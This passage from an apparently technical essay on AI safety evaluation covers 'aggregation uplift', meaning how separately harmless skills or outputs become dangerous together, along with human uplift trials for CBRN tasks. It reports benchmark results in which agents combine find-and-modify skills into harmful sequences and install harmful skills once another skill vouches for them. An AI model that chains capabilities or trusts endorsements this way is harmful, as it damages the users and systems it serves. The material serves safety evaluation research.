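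A stricter control gives the assembler only the most dangerous part. A capable assembler may correct and explain that part, making it more dangerous without combining it with anything. The ordinary comparison is between the combined output and the unedited part, so it would count the danger added by this editing as an effect of aggregation.

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, show how much a control without material can matter. They studied skills, packages of instructions and code that users install in an agent. They gave six models the same request to download and run a program, and changed only the installed skills. The models complied in 17 of 18 runs with no skills, 12 of 18 with an unrelated pair, and 11 of 18 with a pair whose combined capabilities cover the whole operation. Without the first condition, an evaluator might have blamed the second pair for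 its 61% compliance rate. The models in this control had no tools and could only reply in text, so it measures their willingness to comply rather than what the skills would enable them to do.

When a solver does have tools, the result can also depend more on its willingness to comply than on how dangerous the material is. Given the same request, Claude Haiku 4.5 issued the commands to download and run the program in all nine trials, Claude Opus 4.7 issued only the download command in eight, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 always refused. If a solver refuses everything, every condition scores zero, so the measured uplift is zero however dangerous the material is. Evaluators who want to measure the material's danger therefore need a solver that cooperates, or a harmless task that requires the same steps.

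### SCR-Bench

The closest existing template for this kind of test is SCR-Bench, from *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (Xie, Du and colleagues, 2026). Its capability-flow test has 150 cases, each with two skills. Skill A only looks for things, such as files or devices, while skill B can change something. The cases cover access permissions, reporting, device control, network settings and scheduled jobs. Nine models attempted every case five times with neither skill, with A only, with B only, and with both.

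A trial counts as a success only if the agent finds a target in the simulated environment and changes that same target. Describing a harmful action doesn't count, nor does using both skills without meeting these conditions. The average success rates were 0% with neither skill, 0% with A, 1.4% with B and 33.6% with both. B has the higher success rate of the two skills alone, so the average aggregation uplift is 32.2 percentage points, though results differ greatly between models.

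| Model | B only (%) | Both skills (%) | Uplift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 1.5 | 91.5 | 90.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 1.7 | 75.5 | 73.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.6 | 48.1 | 46.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 1.3 | 30.0 | 28.7 |
| GLM-5 | 0.7 | 26.4 | 25.7 |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.3 | 25.5 | 24.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2 | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.7 | 1.3 | −0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.2 | 0.0 | −1.2 |

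For Opus 4.5, the uplift is negative because about nine of 750 trials succeeded with skill B alone and none of 750 succeeded with both skills. Perhaps the harmful purpose was easier to recognize when both skills were present, but a gap this small needs the statistical treatment that a later section describes.

In terms of the four conditions, SCR-Bench has no composed artifact. The agent receives both skills and has to join them itself, so the 32.2 points measure what the extra content adds. Another version of the test comes closer to joining them for the agent, because the prompt tells it to find a target with one skill and act on it with the other. This raised the average only from 33.6% to 35.9%, although Gemini's rate rose from 30.0% to 41.9%. Most of the models that would carry out the harmful sequence evidently didn't need those instructions to do so.

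The scoring rule probably makes the uplift look too large. An agent with only skill A has no means of acting on the target, and an agent with only skill B lacks the skill to find it, so the rule almost guarantees low scores for the parts. An agent with only skill B might still guess a target and damage it, and a hazard score should include that. A fairer rule would count the same harmful end state however the agent reached it.

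SCR-Bench also tests whether an endorsement changes what an agent will install. Five models each received 401 requests to install a harmful skill, once without an endorsement and once after a security-review skill had vouched for it. On average, they installed the harmful skill in 1.1% of trials without the endorsement and 83.9% with it. An endorsement can't install anything by itself, so the request alone is the most dangerous part and the uplift is 82.8 points. Opus 4.5, which never completed the harmful sequence in the main capability-flow test, went from 0% to 100% here. A model's low uplift on one kind of combination is therefore weak evidence that its uplift will be low on another.

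The endorsement test doesn't show whether a different message from another skill would have had some of the same effect. Xie and colleagues' test of risky approvals controls for this better. Across ten models, the approval rate was 15.7% after unrelated text, 27.0% after an ordinary description of a related task, and 34.0% after an advisory skill's favorable assessment, which didn't authorize anything. So 11.3 points of the 18.3-point increase appeared without any advisory skill. In the 52 cases that met a stricter standard, plain findings from an advisory skill led to fewer approvals (18.4%) than the related description (35.1%).

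These tests run in mock environments with simulated files, services, schedules and a skill market, so the scorer can detect every change. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the environments leave out the variety of real skill registries, the policies that real systems enforce while an agent runs, and ordinary operational noise. A real system might ask the user to confirm an action, which would stop many of the harmful sequences. But a real attacker could keep trying combinations until one worked. The success rates are best used to compare conditions, not to forecast how often such harm will occur.

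### Counting suspicious pairs without running them

Running agents is slow, so Wang and colleagues also screened skills by their capabilities alone. They collected 1,520 skills from ClawHub, a public registry, and used text patterns to label each with up to eight capabilities, such as reading files or sending data over the network. They then listed ten forbidden combinations. For example, reading files and sending data together could allow a leak. Of the 1,520 skills, 651 contained no forbidden combination, and these form 211,575 pairs. The *compositional candidate rate* is

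pairs whose joint capabilities match a forbidden combination ÷ pairs in which both skills pass alone.

It came to 47,075 out of 211,575, or 22.25%. The method takes very few resources and can cover a whole registry, but it applies the yes-or-no version of the question to permissions and does not measure hazard.

Many of the candidates are labeling errors. The text patterns match phrases such as "no API keys needed", and their labels agreed only slightly with a language model's. Two language models and then a human auditor examined 200 of the matches. After weighting by how common each forbidden combination was, Wang and colleagues estimated that 18.2% of the matches were real risks, meaning both capabilities existed and the harm was plausible. One pair can match several combinations, so this is not a percentage of pairs. By the same estimate, at most about 6.8% of all the pairs are really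 risky. The only human auditor saw the models' verdicts before deciding, which may have influenced the result.

Even a real risk in this sense causes harm only if the agent uses the two capabilities together, for somebody's harmful purpose or by mistake, and the system lets it. Separate sandboxes for skills, limits on network access, or a request for confirmation could each prevent that. The candidate rate is also too high for the flags to work well as an alarm. Ten skills chosen at random from the 651 form 45 pairs, of which about ten would be flagged on average. The flags are more useful for choosing which pairs to test with a solver.

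Wang and colleagues tested only pairs of skills, but their list of forbidden capability combinations makes this less limiting. Each forbidden combination of three capabilities contains a forbidden combination of two, so any flagged set of skills that pass alone must include a flagged pair. But testing only pairs would miss a hazard that needs three parts at once, which can be found only by testing larger sets.

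### Three parts or more

With n parts there are 2ⁿ possible subsets, including the empty set and the whole. Three parts have eight subsets and five have 32. Scoring all of them shows where the uplift comes from, because it allows evaluators to calculate an *interaction term* for each subset, which is the part of its score that smaller subsets don't account for. For two parts, it is

h({i, j}) − h({i}) − h({j}) + h(∅).

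For a larger set S, one subtracts the unaided score h(∅) and the terms of all its smaller non-empty subsets from h(S). Game theorists call the result a Harsanyi dividend. In the example with 64 people, and with the original solver that makes no mistakes, the calculation gives:

| Answers in the set | Score of each set | Term for each set | Number of sets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/64 | 1/64 | 1 | 1/64 |
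| One | 4/64 | 3/64 | 3 | 9/64 |
| Two | 16/64 | 9/64 | 3 | 27/64 |
| Three | 64/64 | 27/64 | 1 | 27/64 |

The totals add up to 1, the score of the whole. The best part includes the 1/64 and one of the 3/64 terms. The remaining 60/64, or 0.9375, is the aggregation uplift. Of this, 6/64 comes from the separate effects of the other two answers and 54/64 from interaction. As before, this split depends on the scale.

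A *Shapley value* instead divides the total gain among the parts. It is the average amount that a part adds when the parts arrive one at a time, with every order equally likely:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [h(S ∪ {i}) − h(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain part i. An answer that arrives first raises the user's chance by 3/64, one that arrives second by 12/64, and one that arrives third by 48/64. Each answer is equally likely to be in any position, so its Shapley value is the average, 21/64. The three values add up to 63/64, which is the counterfactual uplift, not the aggregation uplift.

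Shapley values don't show the effect of blocking a part. Withholding one of the three answers lowers the user's chance from 1 to 1/4, a fall of 48/64, more than twice that answer's Shapley value. If two notes each contain the full door code, each has a Shapley value of about a half, but removing only one changes nothing. To decide which output to block, evaluators should compare the whole with and without each one.

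Evaluators also have to decide what it means for a part to be absent. *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) tests all 16 combinations of an agent's planning, reasoning, action and reflection modules. An agent can't run without some of these, so each "absent" module is replaced with a default version that uses a small model, Llama 3 8B. The Shapley values therefore measure how much better the tested module is than the default. When several agents contribute outputs, leaving one out could give a different result from replacing it with a harmless one.

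*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) shows what an evaluator can miss by testing only the parts and the whole. Liu tested all 32 subsets of five instruction blocks that developers often add to an agent's prompt: planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. The tasks were harmless questions, so the scores measure performance, not hazard. On math problems, a small Llama model answered 22% correctly with tool use alone and 24% with all five blocks, but 43% with tool use, reasoning and reflection. If these were hazard scores, the whole would look barely more hazardous than tool use alone, but a user who dropped planning and memory would have something far more hazardous than either.

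On questions that require facts from several documents, all five blocks together scored lower (0.177) than the tool-use instructions alone (0.233), on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over ten repeats. The length of the prompt might be the cause. Liu compared the real instructions with meaningless text of the same length, which scored much lower, but that shows only that the instructions are better than nonsense. Adding the meaningless text to the tool-use instructions would have been a better test of whether length lowers the score.

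A combination can also have a large positive interaction term and still score below one of its parts. In Liu's single run of all 32 subsets on the same questions, the largest reported interaction was among tool use, reasoning and reflection, at +0.175 (uncertainty range 0.004 to 0.352). But the three together scored 0.271, slightly below the 0.284 for tool use alone. Adding reasoning or reflection alone to tool use lowered the score, and the positive term mostly reflects the recovery of those losses when both were added. Evaluators should therefore report the subsets' scores along with any claim of synergy.

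### When there are too many subsets

Every additional part doubles the number of subsets. Liu's 32 subsets required 3,200 question attempts for one model on one set of 100 questions. Ten parts would have 1,024 subsets, and twenty would have more than a million. Measuring the aggregation uplift of n parts requires testing only n + 1 sets, each part alone and the whole, so twenty parts require 21. The other subsets are needed only to explain the uplift or to look for a combination more dangerous than the whole.

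A good first addition is the n sets that each leave out one part, because they show which parts are essential to the whole's hazard. Evaluators can also group the parts, for example by agent. Twelve outputs have 4,096 subsets, but if they come from four agents, there are only 16 subsets of agents. But grouping hides any interaction between outputs from the same agent.

Estimating Shapley values doesn't require testing every subset either. Evaluators can add the parts one at a time in many random orders and average how much each part raises the hazard. With ten parts, 50 orders involve fewer than 400 different sets. The estimate may be poor if nearly all the hazard comes from one rare combination, because few of the orders will show what each member of that combination contributes.

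Evaluators can also score a sample of subsets and fit a formula that predicts the rest. The simplest formula gives each part a fixed effect and adds the effects up. Liu found that this explained 92% of the variation in scores among the 32 subsets on the document questions, and 87% when predicting subsets left out of the fitting. Adding a term for every pair of parts lowered the 87% to 75%, because 16 coefficients are too many for 32 scores.

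But most of that success probably came from one dominant part, tool use, and hazards that depend on combinations are harder to predict. In the example with 64 people, the best additive formula for all eight scores explains 71% of the variation, yet it predicts 0.68 for the whole instead of 1. For a user with no answers, it predicts −0.20, which is impossible for a probability. Evaluators who use such a formula should always test the whole directly and set aside some of the larger subsets to check the predictions.

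Starting with the best part and adding whichever part helps most, until nothing helps, can miss the best combination. Liu warns against this kind of search and reports that on the math problems it would stop at tool use, with 22% correct. Liu's own results contradict that example, because tool use with reflection scored 33%, so the search would have continued. The warning is still reasonable, because a part's effect can depend on which other parts are present. Structured reasoning lowered the score on the document questions by 0.068 when Liu added it to tool use alone, but raised it by 0.094 when planning and reflection were already there. And if a vault needs three keys, no one or two of them will open it, so the search would end before trying all three.

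## Measuring uplift to a person

Material can help a language model complete a task without helping a person, or the other way around. A model can compare three long documents in seconds, while a person may overlook the one line that connects them. But a person in a laboratory can see when the instructions mention a red button that the machine doesn't have. To measure how much material helps people, researchers have to give it to some people, withhold it from others, and compare what each group achieves. They often call these experiments human uplift studies.

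### Uplift as a causal effect

To write counterfactual uplift as a causal effect, let Yᵢ(1) be 1 if person i would complete the task with the material and 0 if not, and let Yᵢ(0) be the same for person i without it. Nobody can observe both, because person i either had the material or didn't. Researchers therefore estimate the average for a group:

counterfactual uplift = average of Yᵢ(1) − average of Yᵢ(0).

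Comparing people who chose to use the material with people who didn't can give the wrong answer. Suppose the material has no effect. Half the people are skilled and complete the task 30% of the time, and the rest complete it 10% of the time. If three quarters of the skilled people take the material but one quarter of the others do, those with it will succeed 25% of the time and those without it 15%. The apparent uplift of 10 percentage points arises entirely because skilled people were more likely to take the material. If a coin toss decides who gets it, both groups will on average be half skilled, and both will succeed about 20% of the time.

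The guarantee applies only to the groups as the coin toss assigned them. If members of the comparison group secretly use AI, the difference between the groups shrinks. If researchers then drop those people from the analysis, the groups may no longer be alike. Researchers usually solve this by counting everyone in the group they were assigned to, whatever they did afterwards.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which makes 33 recommendations for such trials, documents disagreement about what "uplift" means. Researchers at RAND use it for any increase in human performance from access to AI. The UK AI Security Institute has used it for studies of how bad actors might carry out harmful tasks with AI, and OpenAI has used it for changes from one model version to the next, which don't involve people. The word also suggests an improvement, although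 the effect may be zero or negative. The guidelines propose that every claim name the population and task, the kind of AI access, the estimated change and its uncertainty, the comparison, and the study period.

The same material gives different people different amounts of uplift. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that experts in a neighboring field may use AI to fill a gap in their knowledge, while experts in the field itself mostly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. A trial that records only whether people finished could therefore find no uplift for experts who finished in half the time. Uplift also depends on what resources the comparison group has. If people without the material can find something equivalent with a search engine, its uplift will be close to zero, however dangerous it looks.

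### Novices in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports what was, when it appeared, the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet only. In 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a type that researchers use to carry genes into cells.

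All participants had four hours of training in using language models before random assignment, so the training could not explain a difference between the groups. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each came from. The models included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were added during the study.

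The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The estimated uplift is −1.4 percentage points, and a rough calculation from these counts gives a 95% range of about −9 to +6. The trial provides evidence against a very large uplift but can't distinguish a small one from none. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the observed rates, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

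Others also expected more. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (people with strong prediction records), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results before they came out. The forecasts were 12% without models and 27% with them.

Results on other measures were more favorable to the language models. In the task of keeping human cells alive, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference was significant. That comparison is weaker evidence because attendance came after random assignment and may have depended on it. After seeing how few people completed the tasks, Hong and colleagues also built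 a statistical model that pooled all five. They estimated that access to language models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes a modest loss, no effect, and more than a doubling.

They also split four of the tasks into 22 steps, and at 21 of those steps a larger share of the group with models had got that far. The 21 results aren't independent, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four, but they suggest that the models helped people get started. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and people who used the models more did no better with the cells than those who used them less.

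The trial's most important limitation for studying aggregation is that participants never joined the steps into one continuous procedure. They received laboratory equipment and several ready-made materials, and didn't have to buy anything or set up a laboratory. The trial therefore measures how well people perform the separate steps of a project, but gives little information about whether they could combine them.

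A pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory covered a shorter but continuous procedure. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. Five had ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet. On the first attempt, three people with o1 finished and one without it did. After a second attempt, the totals were four with o1 and three without. If o1 had no effect and the same four people would have finished on the first attempt anyway, chance alone would put at least three of them in the o1 group about 26% of the time. The researchers helped people who got stuck, so the results don't show what participants would have achieved alone.

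The observations may be more useful than the scores. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT that accepted video and audio kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had none. That problem seemed to go away with o1, but users complained that its answers were so detailed that reading them slowed the work. Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that studies like theirs should record how people succeed and fail at each stage, and shouldn't aim for statistical significance, because people vary too much in aptitude and motivation. Detailed descriptions can show where a person gets stuck, but variation between people is a reason for larger samples. Without them, nobody can tell how large the uplift is, or whether there is any.

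### Novices at a computer

The effect was much larger in a study of biology problems that people can solve at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) used eight sets of problems and allowed participants up to 13 hours on some of them. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% range 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the sets also had scores from experts working without AI, and novices with models did better than the experts on three of those four.

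The design is weaker than Hong and colleagues'. Ten people without a scientific background completed many written problems over two months, alternating on a fixed schedule between working with models and without them. Another 47, who could program, typically did one long task each, with or without models. The alternation controls for differences between people by comparing each person with themselves, but only ten people did the written problems. Some participants also found the questions from two of the public problem sets online.

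In one of the long tasks, the researchers gave both groups the published paper on which the task was based. Finding that paper is a hard part of the problem, so the researchers think that supplying it probably reduced the measured uplift.

Zhang and colleagues also found that language models working alone often scored higher than novices using them. Some participants presumably asked the wrong questions or rejected correct answers, like the people in the earlier meta-analysis who couldn't tell when the AI was right. In those cases, a novice would have done better with the model's finished answer than with hours of access to the model. This is the closest these trials come to evidence that a finished artifact helps a novice more than its ingredients do, but the study was not designed to test that, and the models working alone did not always answer under the same conditions.

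Differences between the models can't explain much of the gap between the laboratory and computer results. Zhang and colleagues' participants had o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4, and these largely overlap with the models in Hong and colleagues' trial. The difference in tasks is a more likely explanation. A correct answer completes a written problem, but in a laboratory the person still has to carry it out by hand.

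The newest of these models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, date from August 2025. In their tests with simulated apps, Lia and Dipta used Claude Fable 5.1 and Zhou and colleagues used GPT-6.1 Sol, both several releases newer. The uplift results describe what novices could do with the models of mid-2025, and current models could provide considerably more uplift.

### Creating a plan and improving one

People can use a model to write a plan from scratch or to improve one they already have, and the benefit may differ. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, measured the two benefits separately. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Several of the researchers work at Amazon, and they tested an unnamed model that had not yet been released.

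The *Threshold Exceedance Criteria* are conditions for researchers to set before a study begins. Some define the participants, who must have some basic scientific training but not too much. Others define which weapons and stages of an attack the study covers. The rest define how the researchers will decide whether the model made a material difference.

A total of 527 people wrote plans for a fictional attacker, divided into three groups:

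- The crossover group planned without the model on the first day and revised their plans with it on the second.
- The control group planned without the model on the first day and then stopped.
- The treatment group planned with the model on the first day and then stopped.

*Generative uplift* is the difference between the plans people wrote with the model and all the first-day plans people wrote without it. *Revisionist uplift* is the difference between the crossover group's revised plans and their own originals. A pool of 67 experts graded the plans without knowing which ones involved the model.

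Gupta and colleagues count uplift as material if, on at least one measure of quality, the generative and revisionist improvements are each statistically significant and at least 10% of the measure's range. Only radiological plans met this standard. The researchers report that they then added safeguards for this domain, and that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds when they retested it.

The chemical results show why a study needs a comparison group. Experts rated 69% of the model-assisted chemical plans as equal to or better than expert instruction, the highest share in any domain, but the study found no material uplift for chemistry. A grader who saw only the model-assisted plans might have concluded that the model was very dangerous, even though people with a search engine did almost as well.

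Requiring both kinds of uplift reduces false alarms but can miss a real effect. If a model greatly helped people start from nothing but did little for people who already had a plan, its effect would not count as material uplift. This is realistic, because in at least one domain the generative and revisionist effects were both statistically significant and had opposite signs.

Another weakness, which affects the revisionist figure but not the generative one, is that nobody in the study spent a second day revising a plan with only a search engine. People may improve a plan just by having more time and looking at it afresh, and the revisionist figure would include that improvement as uplift from the model. A fourth group that revised without the model would have separated the two effects.

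How much a contribution helps a person depends on what they start with. Someone who already has a complete but weak plan can put a separate piece of advice where it belongs, while someone who starts with nothing also has to work out what the pieces are for and how they fit together. The same three contributions could therefore be nearly as useful as a finished artifact to the first person and almost useless to the second.

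### One part against the whole

None of these trials compares people who receive one part with people who receive the whole. Hong, Zhang, Romero-Severson and their colleagues all compared people who had language models with people who didn't, and Gupta and colleagues did the same for new and existing plans. The results estimate counterfactual uplift and can't be converted into aggregation uplift, because nobody measured how well people do with the most dangerous part alone.

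The main change these designs would need is to give participants fixed documents. In the existing trials, participants talk to a model, so the material they receive depends on what they ask. To compare the parts with the whole, researchers would have several agents produce their contributions once and the assembler produce the artifact once, then hand out the results. They would randomly assign each participant to one of the four conditions from the automated tests: ordinary resources only, the best part, all the parts unassembled, or the composed artifact. Everyone would have the same task, time limit, equipment and screen layout.

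People in the existing trials know whether they have an AI model, and this may affect how hard they try. Fixed documents can also reduce this problem, because if three of the four groups receive documents, participants in those groups needn't know whether they have a part or the whole.

The difference between unassembled parts and the artifact would depend heavily on the participants. The following completion rates are invented but show a plausible pattern.

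| Group receives | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary resources only | 2% | 20% |
| Best part | 5% | 30% |
| All parts, unassembled | 6% | 68% |
| Composed artifact | 15% | 70% |

The aggregation uplift is 10 points for novices and 40 for experts. Assembly accounts for 9 of the novices' points, because they can't see how the pieces fit together, while content accounts for 38 of the experts' points. Experts can assemble the pieces unaided, so blocking only the finished artifact would achieve as little against them as against a capable automated solver. A trial with only novices would not show this limitation.

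A person's skill also limits how much the artifact can help. Hong and colleagues' novices had the internet, with its written protocols and videos, and hardly any of them completed the core tasks. Even a perfect document would not have given them the manual skill they needed. People who can already complete the task with ordinary resources have little room to improve. Uplift may therefore be largest for people in between, who can carry out a good plan but would struggle to write one. Hong and colleagues didn't find that prior biology experience changed the effect of the models, but all their participants were near-beginners, so the study could not have revealed a difference between novices and experts.

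Researchers also have to decide whether participants can use a chatbot during the trial. If they can, a novice may ask it to combine the three contributions, which will shrink the gap between the unassembled parts and the artifact. Blocking chatbots makes it easier to see what the person contributes, but allowing them is closer to how people now work. If chatbots are allowed, they count as one of the ordinary resources that every group has.

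### How many people a trial needs

A trial must be large enough to distinguish a real difference from chance. Suppose that 5% of people complete the task with the best part and 15% with the artifact, as in the novice column above. Researchers commonly want an 80% probability of detecting such a difference (the trial's *power*), and accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none. The number of people needed in each group is approximately

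n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and the 0.84 to the 80% power. The terms in square brackets measure how much the two results vary by chance. With p₁ = 0.05 and p₂ = 0.15, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.175 / 0.01, or about 137 people per group. A slightly more cautious formula gives 141, so about 140 per group is a reasonable target. Measuring the aggregation uplift alone would take two groups, or 280 people, and testing all four conditions would take 560.

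That is more than three times as many people as in Hong and colleagues' trial, and the number needed rises steeply as the gap shrinks. If the best part already brings people to 10%, detecting a rise from there to 15% takes about 680 people per group. This problem tends to be worse for aggregation uplift than for counterfactual uplift, because the best part will usually help a little, leaving a smaller difference to detect. Testing every part to find the best one adds a group for each, and the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high.

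*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends accepting only a 0.5% risk of a false positive for new claims about the effects of AI. The 1.96 in the formula then becomes 2.81, and the trial needs about 233 people per group, or 930 in total. It also estimates that testing whether an effect differs between two kinds of people takes about four times as many participants as testing the effect itself. A study with two groups of 140 would therefore need roughly 1,120 people to test whether the gap between parts and artifact is larger for novices than for experts. Recruiting several hundred experts is hardly realistic in most fields.

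A better outcome measure can reduce these numbers. Hong and colleagues' 22 steps provide far more information than pass or fail, particularly when few people finish. Each participant can also take part in several conditions, as the ten in Zhang and colleagues' study did. They would need a different but equally hard puzzle each time, since someone who has seen the whole can't go back to knowing only a part. Rotating the order of the conditions would prevent practice from favoring one of them.

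### Safe stand-in tasks

Researchers can't ethically ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they use a harmless task that requires similar skills. Romero-Severson and colleagues propose five properties for such a task. It should be safe, be hard enough that very few people manage it without AI, resemble what the imagined attacker would have to do, divide into segments that people can attempt even after failing an earlier one, and have results that an instrument can measure.

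They reject any task whose materials are harmless separately but hazardous when mixed, even if the instructions never call for mixing them, because a beginner might do it by mistake. This rule applies directly to trials that compare parts with wholes. Participants in those trials do combine the parts, so the whole has to be as harmless as the parts. The example with 64 people would work well as a test of piecing together private facts if the staff list were fictional.

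Requiring that few people succeed without help makes sense only if the material makes a substantial difference. If nobody succeeds without it and 10% succeed with it, about 80 people per group are enough. But if hardly anyone succeeds in either group, as with Hong and colleagues' core tasks, the trial may provide very little evidence even with 150 people. In the Los Alamos study the task was too easy, since three of the five people without o1 eventually finished. Only a pilot study can show in advance how hard a task is, and even then, Hong and colleagues' pilot tests led them to expect much higher success rates than they found.

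Success on a stand-in is not a hazard score, because a real attacker would also have to obtain materials, avoid attention and keep going after failures, perhaps for years. A volunteer paid by the hour does not face the same demands. A stand-in may also leave out the step at which most real attempts fail, or include one that an attacker could avoid. Gupta and colleagues covered more of these stages by asking for written plans, but nobody carried the plans out. Experts estimated the chances of success by judgment, and they may be wrong in the same direction for every group.

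When a study of aggregation uses a stand-in task, the main danger is that its parts are easier or harder to combine than the real ones. Anyone can match three facts about a fictional employee by the shared name, but technical contributions may use different assumptions or units, and it may take an expert to find the conflict. Researchers should therefore check that the stand-in's parts are about as hard to combine as those of the real task, ideally by asking specialists who have seen both.

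### Trials and the pace of new models

Critics object that a trial takes so long that its results are out of date by publication. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, accepts much of this criticism. One of its researchers helped run Hong and colleagues' trial, which took four people more than a year to prepare. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. Companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it.

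METR proposes running trials alongside the release process, perhaps every six months. Developers would still test each model with benchmarks, which are faster, and the trials would show how well benchmark scores predict what people can do. If regulators needed constant evidence, researchers could keep recruiting participants and give them new models as these appeared. METR puts the cost of the trial at $1.9 million, between its estimates for two leading biology benchmarks, and considers a shortage of skilled staff the bigger obstacle.

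The proposal works only if developers can reverse a decision. A company that runs a model on its own servers can tighten the safeguards if a trial reveals a problem six months later, but it can't recall a model whose files people have already downloaded. METR acknowledges this and adds that trials may underestimate what a model can do, because people are still learning to use it and others will build better tools around it. A result of "no uplift" therefore becomes less reliable over time, while a finding of large uplift remains a warning about every later model that is at least as capable and as easy to use.

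Other researchers are trying to make trials faster. In *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people with experience of such studies and described emerging solutions, such as shared libraries of standard tasks and testing systems that keep track of model versions. These would save much of the preparation, but they wouldn't shorten eight weeks of laboratory work. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also treats the pace of change as an unsolved problem.

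The objection has less force against a trial of fixed documents. Such a trial measures how much specific contributions and a specific artifact help a certain kind of person. A new model doesn't change the documents, but it does change the help people can get with them. As chatbots get better at combining material, the finished artifact's advantage over the unassembled parts should shrink for anyone who uses one. Researchers could check this by repeating only those two conditions with a newer chatbot. They would need to recruit new participants for both groups, because people who sign up a year later may differ from the original participants.

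## Measuring the information in the parts and the whole

Human trials take months, and automated test results depend on the solver. When the hazard is that someone learns a secret, evaluators can sometimes avoid both by calculating how far the material narrows down the possible answers. The units come from information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948.

### Entropy and mutual information

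*Entropy* is a measure of uncertainty. If a hidden fact has n possible values with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, its entropy in bits is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + … + pₙ log₂ pₙ).

When all n values are equally likely, the formula reduces to log₂ n. This is the number of yes-or-no questions it takes to find the value if each question halves the number of candidates. In the example with 64 people, the user starts with log₂ 64 = 6 bits of uncertainty.

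*Mutual information* is the average amount by which some material reduces the entropy. If Y is the hidden fact and X is the material,

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X),

where H(Y | X) is the average entropy that remains after the user has seen the material. One agent's answer leaves 16 candidates, or 4 bits, so it gives 2 bits of information. All three answers leave one candidate and no uncertainty, so the whole gives 6 bits.

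The whole therefore gives 6 bits, which is 4 more than the best part but equal to the sum of the three parts (2 + 2 + 2). Likewise, the three answers showed no interaction on the logarithmic scale. When the remaining candidates are equally likely, each bit doubles the user's chance of guessing correctly.

### Leakage as better guessing

The number of bits an answer gives doesn't always reflect how much it helps the user guess. Suppose an agent says only whether the person is number 17 on the 64-person staff list. A "yes" gives all 6 bits, but its probability is only 1/64. A "no" removes one candidate and gives about 0.02 bits. The mutual information is the average weighted by probability, about 0.12 bits, but the answer doubles the user's chance of guessing correctly, from 1/64 to 2/64.

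Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024), in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, measure leakage by the guess itself:

leakage = log₂ (chance that the best guess is right with the material ÷ chance without it).

The answer about number 17 leaks 1 bit on this measure. Each of the three attributes leaks 2 bits, the same as its mutual information. For a user who gets one attempt, the guessing measure is closer to the hazard score because both depend only on how often that attempt succeeds.

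Stadler and colleagues also define the leakage from a second source to someone who already has the first. It is the logarithm of the ratio of the chance with both sources to the chance with the first alone. If the first source is the best part and the second is everything else, this is aggregation uplift written as a ratio instead of a difference. In the example it is log₂ (1 ÷ 1/16), or 4 bits. They defined it for a different problem, in which a company receives a processed version of a customer's photo to verify the customer's identity. They wanted to know how much the company could infer beyond the result the customer had agreed to reveal.

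### Shares that reveal nothing alone

Each of the three attributes reveals something, but parts that reveal nothing separately can together identify a person. Suppose the staff list numbers people from 0 to 63. One agent picks a random number in that range and reports it. Another adds the random number to the person's number, subtracts 64 if the total is 64 or more, and reports the result. Each report alone is a random number that leaves all 64 people equally likely, so it gives 0 bits. A user with both reports can undo the addition and find the person, so together they give 6 bits.

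*The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same effect with an encrypted letter and a second letter that explains how to decrypt it.

| Contributions | Best part (bits) | Sum of parts (bits) | Whole (bits) | Whole minus best part (bits) | Whole minus sum (bits) | Aggregation uplift (probability) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
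| Three different attributes | 2 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0.9375 |
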